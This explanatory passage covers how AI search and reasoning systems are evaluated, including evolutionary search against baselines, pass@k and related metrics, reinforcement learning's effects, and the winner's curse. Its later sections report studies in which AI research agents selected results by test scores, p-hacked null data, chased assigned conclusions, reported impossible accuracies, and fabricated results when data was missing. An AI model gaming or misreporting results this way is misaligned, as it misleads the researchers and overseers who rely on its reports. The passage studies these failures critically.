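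AlphaEvolve's advantage doesn't establish that evolution matters, because ShinkaEvolve is also an evolutionary system and it did worst of all, with 402. The advantage could have come from AlphaEvolve's budget, prompts or scoring. Georgiev and colleagues describe asking AlphaEvolve for a fixed number of spheres and penalising it by the total amount of overlap, so that an arrangement could improve gradually before it became valid. Separating these explanations would require rerunning AlphaEvolve with each one changed in turn. AlphaEvolve's 593 is no longer the record. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that AI agents that could inspect and build on one another's solutions have since reached 604.

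### Machine-learning and programming competitions

Gideoni and colleagues ran a second comparison on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They matched elapsed time, giving each method 24 hours on the same hardware. The rival system was AIDE, which its developers built specifically for such competitions.

Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six of the ten competitions, and independent sampling beat it on two. Sequential sampling and AIDE each scored well enough for a medal in five competitions, but all five of sequential sampling's scores were at silver level or above, compared with three of AIDE's. These baselines were less simple than the mathematical ones. A program written in one go almost never ran, because the competition's description left out small details of the data, so Gideoni and colleagues let the model read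 the error messages and repair each program. They conclude that this feedback is essential here. AIDE's memory of past programs and its selection by score seem to have added little.

In a third comparison, on ten hard optimisation problems such as those in programming contests, each method could generate 50 programs. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. (A further experiment, on designing scaffolds for AI agents, gave results too noisy to rank the methods this way.)

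### Changing the search space

If different methods keep arriving at similar answers, perhaps the search space sets the limit. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with the uncertainty inequality. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric about zero, and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, then for some constant C

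A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C.

Nobody knows the largest C for which this always holds. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on C, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

There are infinitely many functions to choose from, so people have to pick a manageable family. AlphaEvolve used one that the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger had proposed:

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), where z = √(2π) · x.

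The H's are Hermite polynomials. Every function in this family is its own Fourier transform, so the product is A(f)². The conditions then hold as long as f(0) = 0, which leaves three coefficients to choose. The three mathematicians had found a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum from α₃ to α₇, which allows many more functions. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the large numbers in the original versions caused numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new formulation therefore improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had within the old formulation.

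But Cohn and Gonçalves had already obtained a better value than 0.3482. They reached 0.3283 by building a function from Laguerre polynomials, another standard sequence, and choosing the points where it touches zero without crossing it. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve this formulation, it matched 0.3283 with six such points and reached 0.3216 with twelve.

| Family of functions | Who proposed it | Best bound by people | Best bound by AI systems |
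|---|---|---|---|
| Hermite polynomials, up to α₃ | Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| Hermite polynomials, up to α₇, rescaled | Gideoni and colleagues | – | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials with chosen touching points | Cohn and Gonçalves | 0.3283 | 0.3216 |

*Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) still lists AlphaEvolve's last bound, 0.3216, as the best known, though it gives the square root, a radius of 0.5671. But Georgiev and colleagues note that Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves have announced an unpublished bound of 0.3102. The function behind the new bound seems to be of a different kind, so AlphaEvolve might need another formulation to find it.

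People supplied the insight behind the large improvements here, though some steps took more insight than others. Adding more terms to a sum is a routine thing to try, whereas Cohn and Gonçalves found a better way to describe the functions. AlphaEvolve deserves some credit for the improvement from 0.3283 to 0.3216, but Georgiev and colleagues didn't run a simple baseline with the same formulation, so a search using less compute might have achieved the same result.

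The test is also limited because the researchers fixed the family of functions in advance, so none of the systems could propose a better one. We can tell from the experiment who supplied the formulation in this case, but not whether a language model could have thought of that formulation.

Gideoni and colleagues also did the reverse and shrank the search space. When they capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods reached 2.514. When they allowed only ten steps in the functions for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, all three reached 0.3824. On the second autocorrelation inequality, with the same restriction, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.868 and the baselines 0.867.

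Without the restriction, the comparison on that last problem is less clear. AlphaEvolve's 0.8962 came from a quick experiment. After two researchers reported 0.9016 using gradient-based optimisation, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It found on its own that gradient-based methods worked well, and eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. A large search space helps only if the method can search it, and nobody has shown that a simple baseline could do this at any budget.

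### When feedback is worth its cost

Several studies from 2026 fix the total budget and test how much it helps to build on earlier candidates. Beck and colleagues tested perhaps the simplest method, which they call hill sampling. The model proposes many edits to a single program, the best-scoring edited version replaces the program if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats. Hill sampling keeps no database of earlier programs and does nothing to keep them diverse.

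With the same number of model responses, hill sampling beat repeated sampling on circle packing and did best on the minimum-overlap problem, while the methods did about equally well on sums and differences of sets. Hill sampling's best results, some from runs with longer time limits, were slightly better than AlphaEvolve's on circle packing (2.635983 against 2.635863) and minimum overlap (0.380898 against 0.380923). The circle-packing result took under five hours on eight graphics processors, using an open model with 20 billion parameters. So keeping the best program can help, even if the other parts of evolutionary search don't.

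Oved and colleagues were more sceptical about evolutionary search. With the same number of tokens, it beat independent sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of their 15 combinations of method and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolutionary search won there by 23 to 28 percent, apparently because it helps to keep editing a good arrangement.

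They describe evolution's advantage as often an accounting artefact, but their own figures are a reason to treat that claim with care. After they excluded the cheating programs, evolution's average lead was only 9 percent at equal numbers of programs and 7 percent at equal tokens. Giving independent sampling about six times as many attempts hardly helped, because it had nearly stopped improving. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have widened the gap.

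A lead of 5 percent can also be large. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary methods beat independent sampling by 4 percent, while AlphaEvolve's published record improved on the previous one by less than 0.1 percent. Independent sampling was therefore not nearly as good for setting a record.

Results also depend on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead at equal tokens was 30 percent, and its lead on the broadcasting task was over 50 percent. Xing and colleagues also found that the benefit of evolution over one large batch of samples varied with the model, the task and the budget. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the benefit was 0.119 for one model on circle packing with 128 calls, but only 0.016 in a case where scores had nearly reached their ceiling. In *Continually self-improving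 AI* (2026), a search with GPT-5 for better ways to train a small language model outperformed independent sampling after the first round of feedback, at the same number of samples.

These findings show that the advantage of evolutionary search is often small and has to be measured separately for each kind of task and model, but not that evolutionary search is always useless. Gideoni and colleagues expect simple methods to stay competitive at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. However, there is evidence that independent sampling levels off, which is a reason to doubt that simple methods will stay competitive everywhere.

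### What a tie says about the model

When a simple baseline matches an elaborate system, the result may still have involved understanding as well as search. Both systems use the same language model, so comparing them doesn't measure what the model contributed.

In the earlier example, the proposer contributed 30 bits because the system needed only 2¹⁰ candidates. If independent sampling also needs 2¹⁰, the system's extra machinery contributed none of those bits. All 30 came from the model, with its prompt and search space, and they could reflect insight, retrieval or a good formulation by people. A model that understood the problem perfectly would solve it on the first attempt, so its insight would make independent sampling tie with every other system.

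A model that remembered the answer would produce the same tie. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve several classical inequalities for which mathematicians already knew the best functions. For one of them, the Hausdorff–Young inequality, it proposed the right function, a bell curve, either immediately or within one or two steps. They attributed this to the model recognising the problem and recalling the known result. More search could not have improved much on that performance, but it is poor evidence of insight.

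Researchers can learn about the model's contribution to a result by keeping the search method fixed and changing the model. Beck and colleagues did this on the minimum-overlap problem, where replacing one open model with another improved the bound from 0.380898 to 0.380882. This kind of test shows that one model is better than another at proposing solutions to a given problem, but not whether the difference comes from better understanding, better recall or just more often writing code that runs.

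## Chance success and the pass@k measure

We can test whether a success was lucky by running the same system on the same problem many more times and counting how often it succeeds again. The first success was probably luck if the system never succeeds again, and wasn't if it succeeds in 90 of 100 reruns. Most cases fall in between, and the lower a system's success rate on a problem, the luckier each success is.

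The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), similarly counts an event as lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in most nearby possible worlds, which differ only slightly from ours and share the relevant starting conditions. A lottery winner would have lost if the balls had tumbled a little differently. Rerunning an AI system with fresh random draws is a practical way to sample these worlds. A theorem is true in every possible world, so the reruns test whether the same method would still have reached a proof.

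Whether a success was luck depends on what counts as one run. Suppose a single sample from a model solves a problem with probability 0.001. Someone who draws one sample and gets a solution is very lucky. But a pipeline that draws 10,000 samples and checks them all will succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time, so its success is the expected outcome of a search. As with the measure in bits, a high success rate can come from either retrieval or insight.

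### From one attempt to k attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, researchers work this out for each problem and average the results.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

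estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Any given set of k samples contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k, so the estimator is right on average. The more obvious method, putting c/n in place of p, gives answers that are too low on average. With one success in ten samples, for example, exactly half of all sets of five include the success, so the estimator gives 0.5 for pass@5. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41.

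The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't describe an evolutionary search or an agent that reads its own earlier failures. A run of failures also doesn't prove that a system can't solve a problem. A system that succeeds on 1.2 percent of attempts has about a 5 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

### How guessing inflates the score

Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible answers and a program with no mathematical ability guesses among them at random. Its success rate is 0.001 per guess, so its pass@100 is about 10 percent and its pass@1000 is about 63 percent. The example is realistic because every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many AI researchers use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999.

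Some benchmarks have even fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on a set of probability questions whose answers had only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the model's pass@k reached 100 percent.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, recommend keeping k between about 2 and 32 to limit this effect. But the safe range depends on how many answers are plausible. With 30 possible answers, random guessing already gives a pass@32 of 66 percent. When the task is a formal proof or a long program, guessing has almost no chance of success even at a very large k.

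### Averages that hide opposite systems

Two systems can have the same pass@1 even if only one of them depends on luck. Suppose system A always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, while system B solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but only B's successes depend on chance.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
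| pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Cover@0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| Cover@0.8 | 50% | 0% |

More attempts don't help A, whereas B solves nearly every problem within ten attempts. Pass^k instead gives the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a single problem. It suits tasks where every failure does harm, and on such tasks A is far better than B.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the fraction of problems that a system solves with a success rate of at least τ. When τ is low, the measure shows how many problems the system can solve at least sometimes, and when τ is high, it shows how many the system solves reliably. Plotting Cover@τ against τ shows the whole distribution of success rates. System A's curve is flat at 50 percent, while system B's stays at 100 percent up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to zero.

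Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

When k is 1, all thresholds have equal weight. When k is 100, over 99 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on whether the system succeeds occasionally. If one system's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse doesn't hold, because B's pass@k is never lower than A's even though A's Cover@τ is higher at every threshold above 0.5.

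The choice of threshold matters. On five kinds of mathematical problem that differed from its training problems, an open Qwen model solved 14.9 percent when the threshold was a success rate of 0.2, but only 1.1 percent when it was 0.8. After additional training with the most effective method that Dragoi and colleagues tested, it solved 33.6 and 23.3 percent at those thresholds, respectively. Cover@τ still depends only on the final answer, so a system that reliably reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets full credit.

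None of these measures shows how uncertain an estimate is. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use the observed attempts to calculate how probable each possible success rate is. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2). The method also gives a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. They advise against declaring one model better than another when the two models' intervals overlap.

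In reruns on open conjectures, GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and two others in one of three attempts each. If we ignore differences in budget and set-up, the 95 percent interval for the success rate is 59 to 99.6 percent for the first conjecture and 7 to 81 percent for each of the others. Three attempts are therefore far too few to tell whether a success was lucky.

Over a whole benchmark, the Bayesian score ranks systems in the same order as average accuracy, so systems A and B tie again. The difference between them appears only on single problems. After ten attempts at each problem, the interval for the success rate is about 72 to 99.8 percent on a problem that A solved all ten times, and 23 to 77 percent on one that B solved five times.

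Hariri and colleagues also found that their rankings of 11 language models settled sooner than rankings by pass@k. On problems from one mathematics competition, their rankings settled after about 44 attempts per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. However, they counted a ranking as settled once it matched the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts, which favours their score because pass@k measures something other than average accuracy.

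### Does reinforcement learning add ability or concentrate it?

Pass@k at large k is central to a dispute about how language models learn to reason. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This usually raises pass@1. The dispute is about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not, or whether training has only made lucky successes reliable.

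In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes models more efficient at sampling solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

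To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

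Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k overstates the base model's ability. They count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Training made less difference on two easier benchmarks and did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

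They also argue on theoretical grounds that training favours correct reasoning on average, even though the program checks only the answer. They assume that correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to a correct answer, so it earns the reward more often. The argument fails where a model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting that reasoning short. It also tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure either.

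In their reply, Wen and colleagues used a small language model to grade the reasoning. They had it grade each solution several times and checked some of its hardest judgements by hand, but a grader that sometimes accepts flawed reasoning will make more mistakes as k grows. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' strong showing on the AIME, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

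Several newer studies support the view that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples per problem. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training helped by changing the model's choice of token at a few points where it was uncertain, usually to one the base model already ranked highly. A method without reinforcement learning matched the improvement using much less compute.

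The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 in one trained model and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can solve. On a benchmark of 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) found that training raised pass@1 from 10.2 to 25.1 percent and lowered pass@256 from 69.1 to 68.3 percent, but the drop is about as large as the variation between training runs.

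Zhou gives a plausible mechanism for losses. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and training uses groups of eight attempts. All eight fail in 92 percent of groups, and a group without a success gives the model nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's output less varied, so the rare solution can disappear. Zhou reports that the losses fell mainly on problems of this kind, though the paper's counts are hard to reconcile, since it lists about 200 lost problems overall but about 650 in this category alone. Narrowing isn't inevitable, because when Zhou changed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems, pass@256 rose to 73.0 percent and pass@1 to 29.0 percent.

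There is also evidence that training can widen a model's range. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that pass@1024 on mathematics mostly fell after training. But on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. In a separate comparison on 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, but 12.7 percent of its responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

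Those strategies may not have been new. A strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in any of 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues themselves show mathematically that training can raise pass@k at a given budget just by making rare strategies more common.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger expansion. They identified problems that a model could barely solve or not quite solve, showed it a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of them, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the base models hadn't solved in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The teacher's solutions may explain part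 of this gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that worked solutions extend the range of problems a model can solve. The base models would probably also have solved some of the 538 with another 256 attempts.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that the apparent limits come from all-or-nothing rewards. With such rewards, a small model failed to learn a behaviour that it initially showed about 0.5 percent of the time. With rewards for partial progress, the rate rose to nearly 50 percent. This was a large practical change, but the behaviour was already within the model's reach, since a 0.5 percent success rate gives a pass@1000 of over 99 percent.

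In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. Qu cites a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions f and g separately, and then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. If some of the skills are missing, the model probably needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, mastering every separate skill wasn't always enough. Some models made no progress because they never produced a complete solution to reward, but they began to improve after a few worked examples of the combination.

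On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. It also seems able to extend the range of problems a model can solve when something else first makes success possible. But these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may be weak evidence about the much larger models that have settled open conjectures.

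Part of the dispute is also over what to call a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "the base model could already solve it" means little unless we say how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose training raises a success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2. By the measure of optimisation power used earlier, the model has gained 9 bits, whether or not we call that a new ability. If the original rate was 1 in a trillion, we would not have found the solution in any realistic number of attempts, so for practical purposes the ability is new.

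A model's average can also rise while it loses the ability to solve particular problems. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) therefore warns that a better pass@k doesn't prove that training preserved the model's earlier abilities. To check that, researchers have to compare the model before and after training, problem by problem.

### When a large k is legitimate

Suppose a system proves a conjecture in one attempt out of 1,000, and a proof assistant accepts the proof. If the checker is sound, that one success establishes the theorem despite the 999 failures, and k only measures what the proof cost. A system with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, and about 3/p for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At p = 0.001 and $10 per attempt, the average cost is $10,000, and a team would need about $30,000 for a 95 percent chance of success.

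With a flawed checker, a large k brings back the problem of false answers described earlier: a checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one in 10,000 bad attempts. (Picking the highest of many noisy scores causes a related problem.)

A benchmark's answer key is a checker too, but it exists only because somebody already knows the answers. When a model has a pass@1000 of 63 percent on a benchmark, researchers can use the key to find the correct answers among its attempts. If the same model made 1,000 attempts at an open question with a numerical answer and no way to test it, nobody could tell which answer, if any, was right.

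Majority voting is a common substitute for a checker, but Yue and colleagues note that it can miss a correct answer the model produced. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and widely scattered answers the rest of the time. Its pass@100 is 99.997 percent, but a vote over 100 samples will almost certainly choose the wrong answer, and drawing more samples makes that more certain.

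## Picking the best of many noisy measurements

If a team tests 1,000 methods on a benchmark and reports the one with the highest score, that method may be no better than the others. Every score is partly chance, and the highest one probably had unusually good luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. A proof that a system finds once in 1,000 attempts doesn't have this problem, because luck affects only whether the system finds the proof, not whether the proof is correct.

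### How far chance raises the best score

Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and a team tests each on 100 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. By the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 100 normally distributed scores is about 2.5 standard errors above the average. The winner will therefore score about 62.5 percent, and the team could report a 12-point gain from a method with no advantage.

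Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives a general bound. Let σ be the standard error, and let X₁, …, X_N be the chance errors of N methods. For any positive number s,

e^(s·E[max X]) ≤ E[e^(s·max X)] ≤ E[e^(sX₁)] + … + E[e^(sX_N)] = N · e^(s²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of s gives

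E[max X] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The bound is too high for small N, but it shows how slowly the excess grows:

| Equally good methods | Bound, 100 questions each | Expected best score, 100 questions each | Expected best score, 10,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.7% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 65.2% | 62.5% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 68.6% | 66.2% | 51.6% |

Adding questions helps much more than cutting the number of methods, because 100 times as many questions make every chance error ten times smaller.

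The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. Methods may share code or a language model, and they usually answer the same questions. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the best of our 100 methods scores about 56 percent. With moderate correlation, the excess still grows as methods are added. *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables* (Hartigan, 2014) proves that for large N the maximum is at least about λ√(2 ln N) standard errors, where λ depends on the correlations and equals 1 − ρ in this example.

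Real methods also differ in quality, so picking the best score still helps. Suppose the true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the standard error is still 5. The best of 100 scores will be about 13.5 points above the average, but only 2² / (2² + 5²) of that lead, or 1.9 points, will be real on average. The team has found a better method than most, but the gain it reports is about seven times too large.

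### Agent scaffolds chosen on too few questions

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they compared ways of designing *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model repeatedly to solve a task. They tested two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling. For each method, they evaluated roughly 50 to 90 scaffolds on questions from the 2024 AIME competition, then tested the best one on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they wrote a majority-vote scaffold by hand, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

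To save money, researchers usually choose scaffolds using only about 100 answers, including repeated answers to the same questions. In this experiment, every automatically designed scaffold lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while majority vote lost about 5 and scored best on the 2025 test. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which could explain majority vote's drop. The additional loss of 5 points or more for the automatically designed scaffolds looks like the winner's curse.

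Further measurements support this explanation. When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, the accuracies on the 2024 questions were lower than the search had recorded. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling also vanished, and a single run of ShinkaEvolve had a 49 percent chance of doing better.

They then tried a two-stage evaluation, which tests every scaffold on a small set of questions and retests only the promising ones on a larger set. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that did as well on the 2025 questions as a majority vote over ten answers. This fixed much of the selection problem, but the search still found nothing better than the simple handwritten design.

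The two-stage method saves money. One evaluation of one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, and reducing the standard deviation to half a point for every scaffold would take more than 60 answers per question, over 20 times the usual cost. For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers, or ten repetitions of a 30-question competition. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but 30 questions are still a small sample of mathematics, so 300 different questions would support a broader claim.

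*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a search for reward functions. During the search, the best candidate from an evolutionary method scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. With fresh random seeds, the scores of all three evolutionary finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and the random-search winner came out slightly ahead, at 0.632 to 0.596. But the scores of all three random-search finalists rose, which the winner's curse doesn't predict. The two groups had different seeds, which may explain part of the reversal.

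### How AI scientist systems choose what to report

Some AI systems carry out machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper and choose which of their experiments to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answers in training.

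Machine-learning researchers normally train on one part of the data, choose between models using a second part, the validation data, and keep the test data for a single final measurement. To check whether the systems followed this practice, Luo and colleagues gave each one sets of five finished experiments. In the control condition, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the other condition, they reversed the test scores, so the best experiment by the legitimate measures had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices in each condition:

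| System | Chose the best by validation: control | Reversed | Chose the worst by validation: control | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems were clearly using the test scores to choose. The effect on real projects would usually be smaller, because validation and test scores rarely conflict so completely.

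Luo and colleagues also asked each system to choose four benchmarks out of 20. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best previous scores, it took 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group, up from 18 percent without them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour good results. Neither system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two accuracy measures.

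Luo and colleagues also mislabelled 20 or 30 percent of the test examples, so a sound method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used a subset of the data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

### Agents that search for significance

In many sciences, researchers judge a finding by its *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less is "significant", so when there is no effect, a single test planned in advance gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time. Trying many analyses and reporting a significant one, known as *p-hacking*, makes false positives much more common.

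Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether AI agents do this. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants each, in which the programme had no effect on anything. They then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data. The agents reported significant results at these rates:

| Agent | Trials with a significant result |
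|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The individual analyses were sound. On new simulated data, the agents' programs gave false positives only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time, so the problem was the choice of analysis. The agents could choose among nine outcomes at two dates, as well as subgroups and types of regression. If the 18 outcome tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60 percent of the time. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this search, but researchers routinely make such requests.

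GPT-6-Luna did much the same with data from three published studies after Gunsilius and colleagues had inserted a fake treatment or shuffled the real one. It reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 datasets.

Agents can also search for a conclusion that fits a belief. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, but their results diverged as they tried more analyses, and choosing which one to report widened the gap. On immigration, the gap was 72 percent as large as one found among human research teams. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86 percent of the 160 reports, and a majority of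 human reviewers passed 78 percent of a sample of 40. Each analysis cost about $1.68.

Newer models may not show this effect. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna found significant effects in 98 percent of the empty trials, so a model that resists an assigned belief can still search for significance.

Whether a model selects results by significance also depends on the task. Sonnet 5.5 reported false effects in 74 percent of the simulated trials, but it showed no sign of selecting by significance when Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for the most statistically compelling finding in a well-known dataset on the minimum wage. It wrote that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 "would overstate the evidence". It mentioned the original study in 19 percent of runs, but disguising the data made little difference.

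Pressure to confirm a result can also lead to fabrication, which is a different fault. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included some tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code correctly reported the problem in 100 percent of these tasks without prompts that nudged it towards the published result, and in 70 percent with them. In the rest, it made up plausible results using numbers from the published paper.

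### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to test the winner once on untouched data. In the example above, the method that scored 62.5 percent would score about 50 percent on 100 new questions. But if the team tests several winners on the same new questions and reports the best, the problem returns. Setting data aside also leaves less for the rest of the study. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect using all its data has only about a 51 percent chance using half.

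Without new data, researchers can *adjust for multiple comparisons*. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 100 methods need a p-value of 0.0005 instead of 0.05. With 100 questions and a baseline of 50 percent, a method would then need 67 correct answers instead of 59. This stricter threshold raises the risk of missing real improvements. A method with a true accuracy of 60 percent has about a 62 percent chance of reaching 59, but only a 9 percent chance of reaching 67. Restoring the 62 percent chance would take more than three times as many questions.

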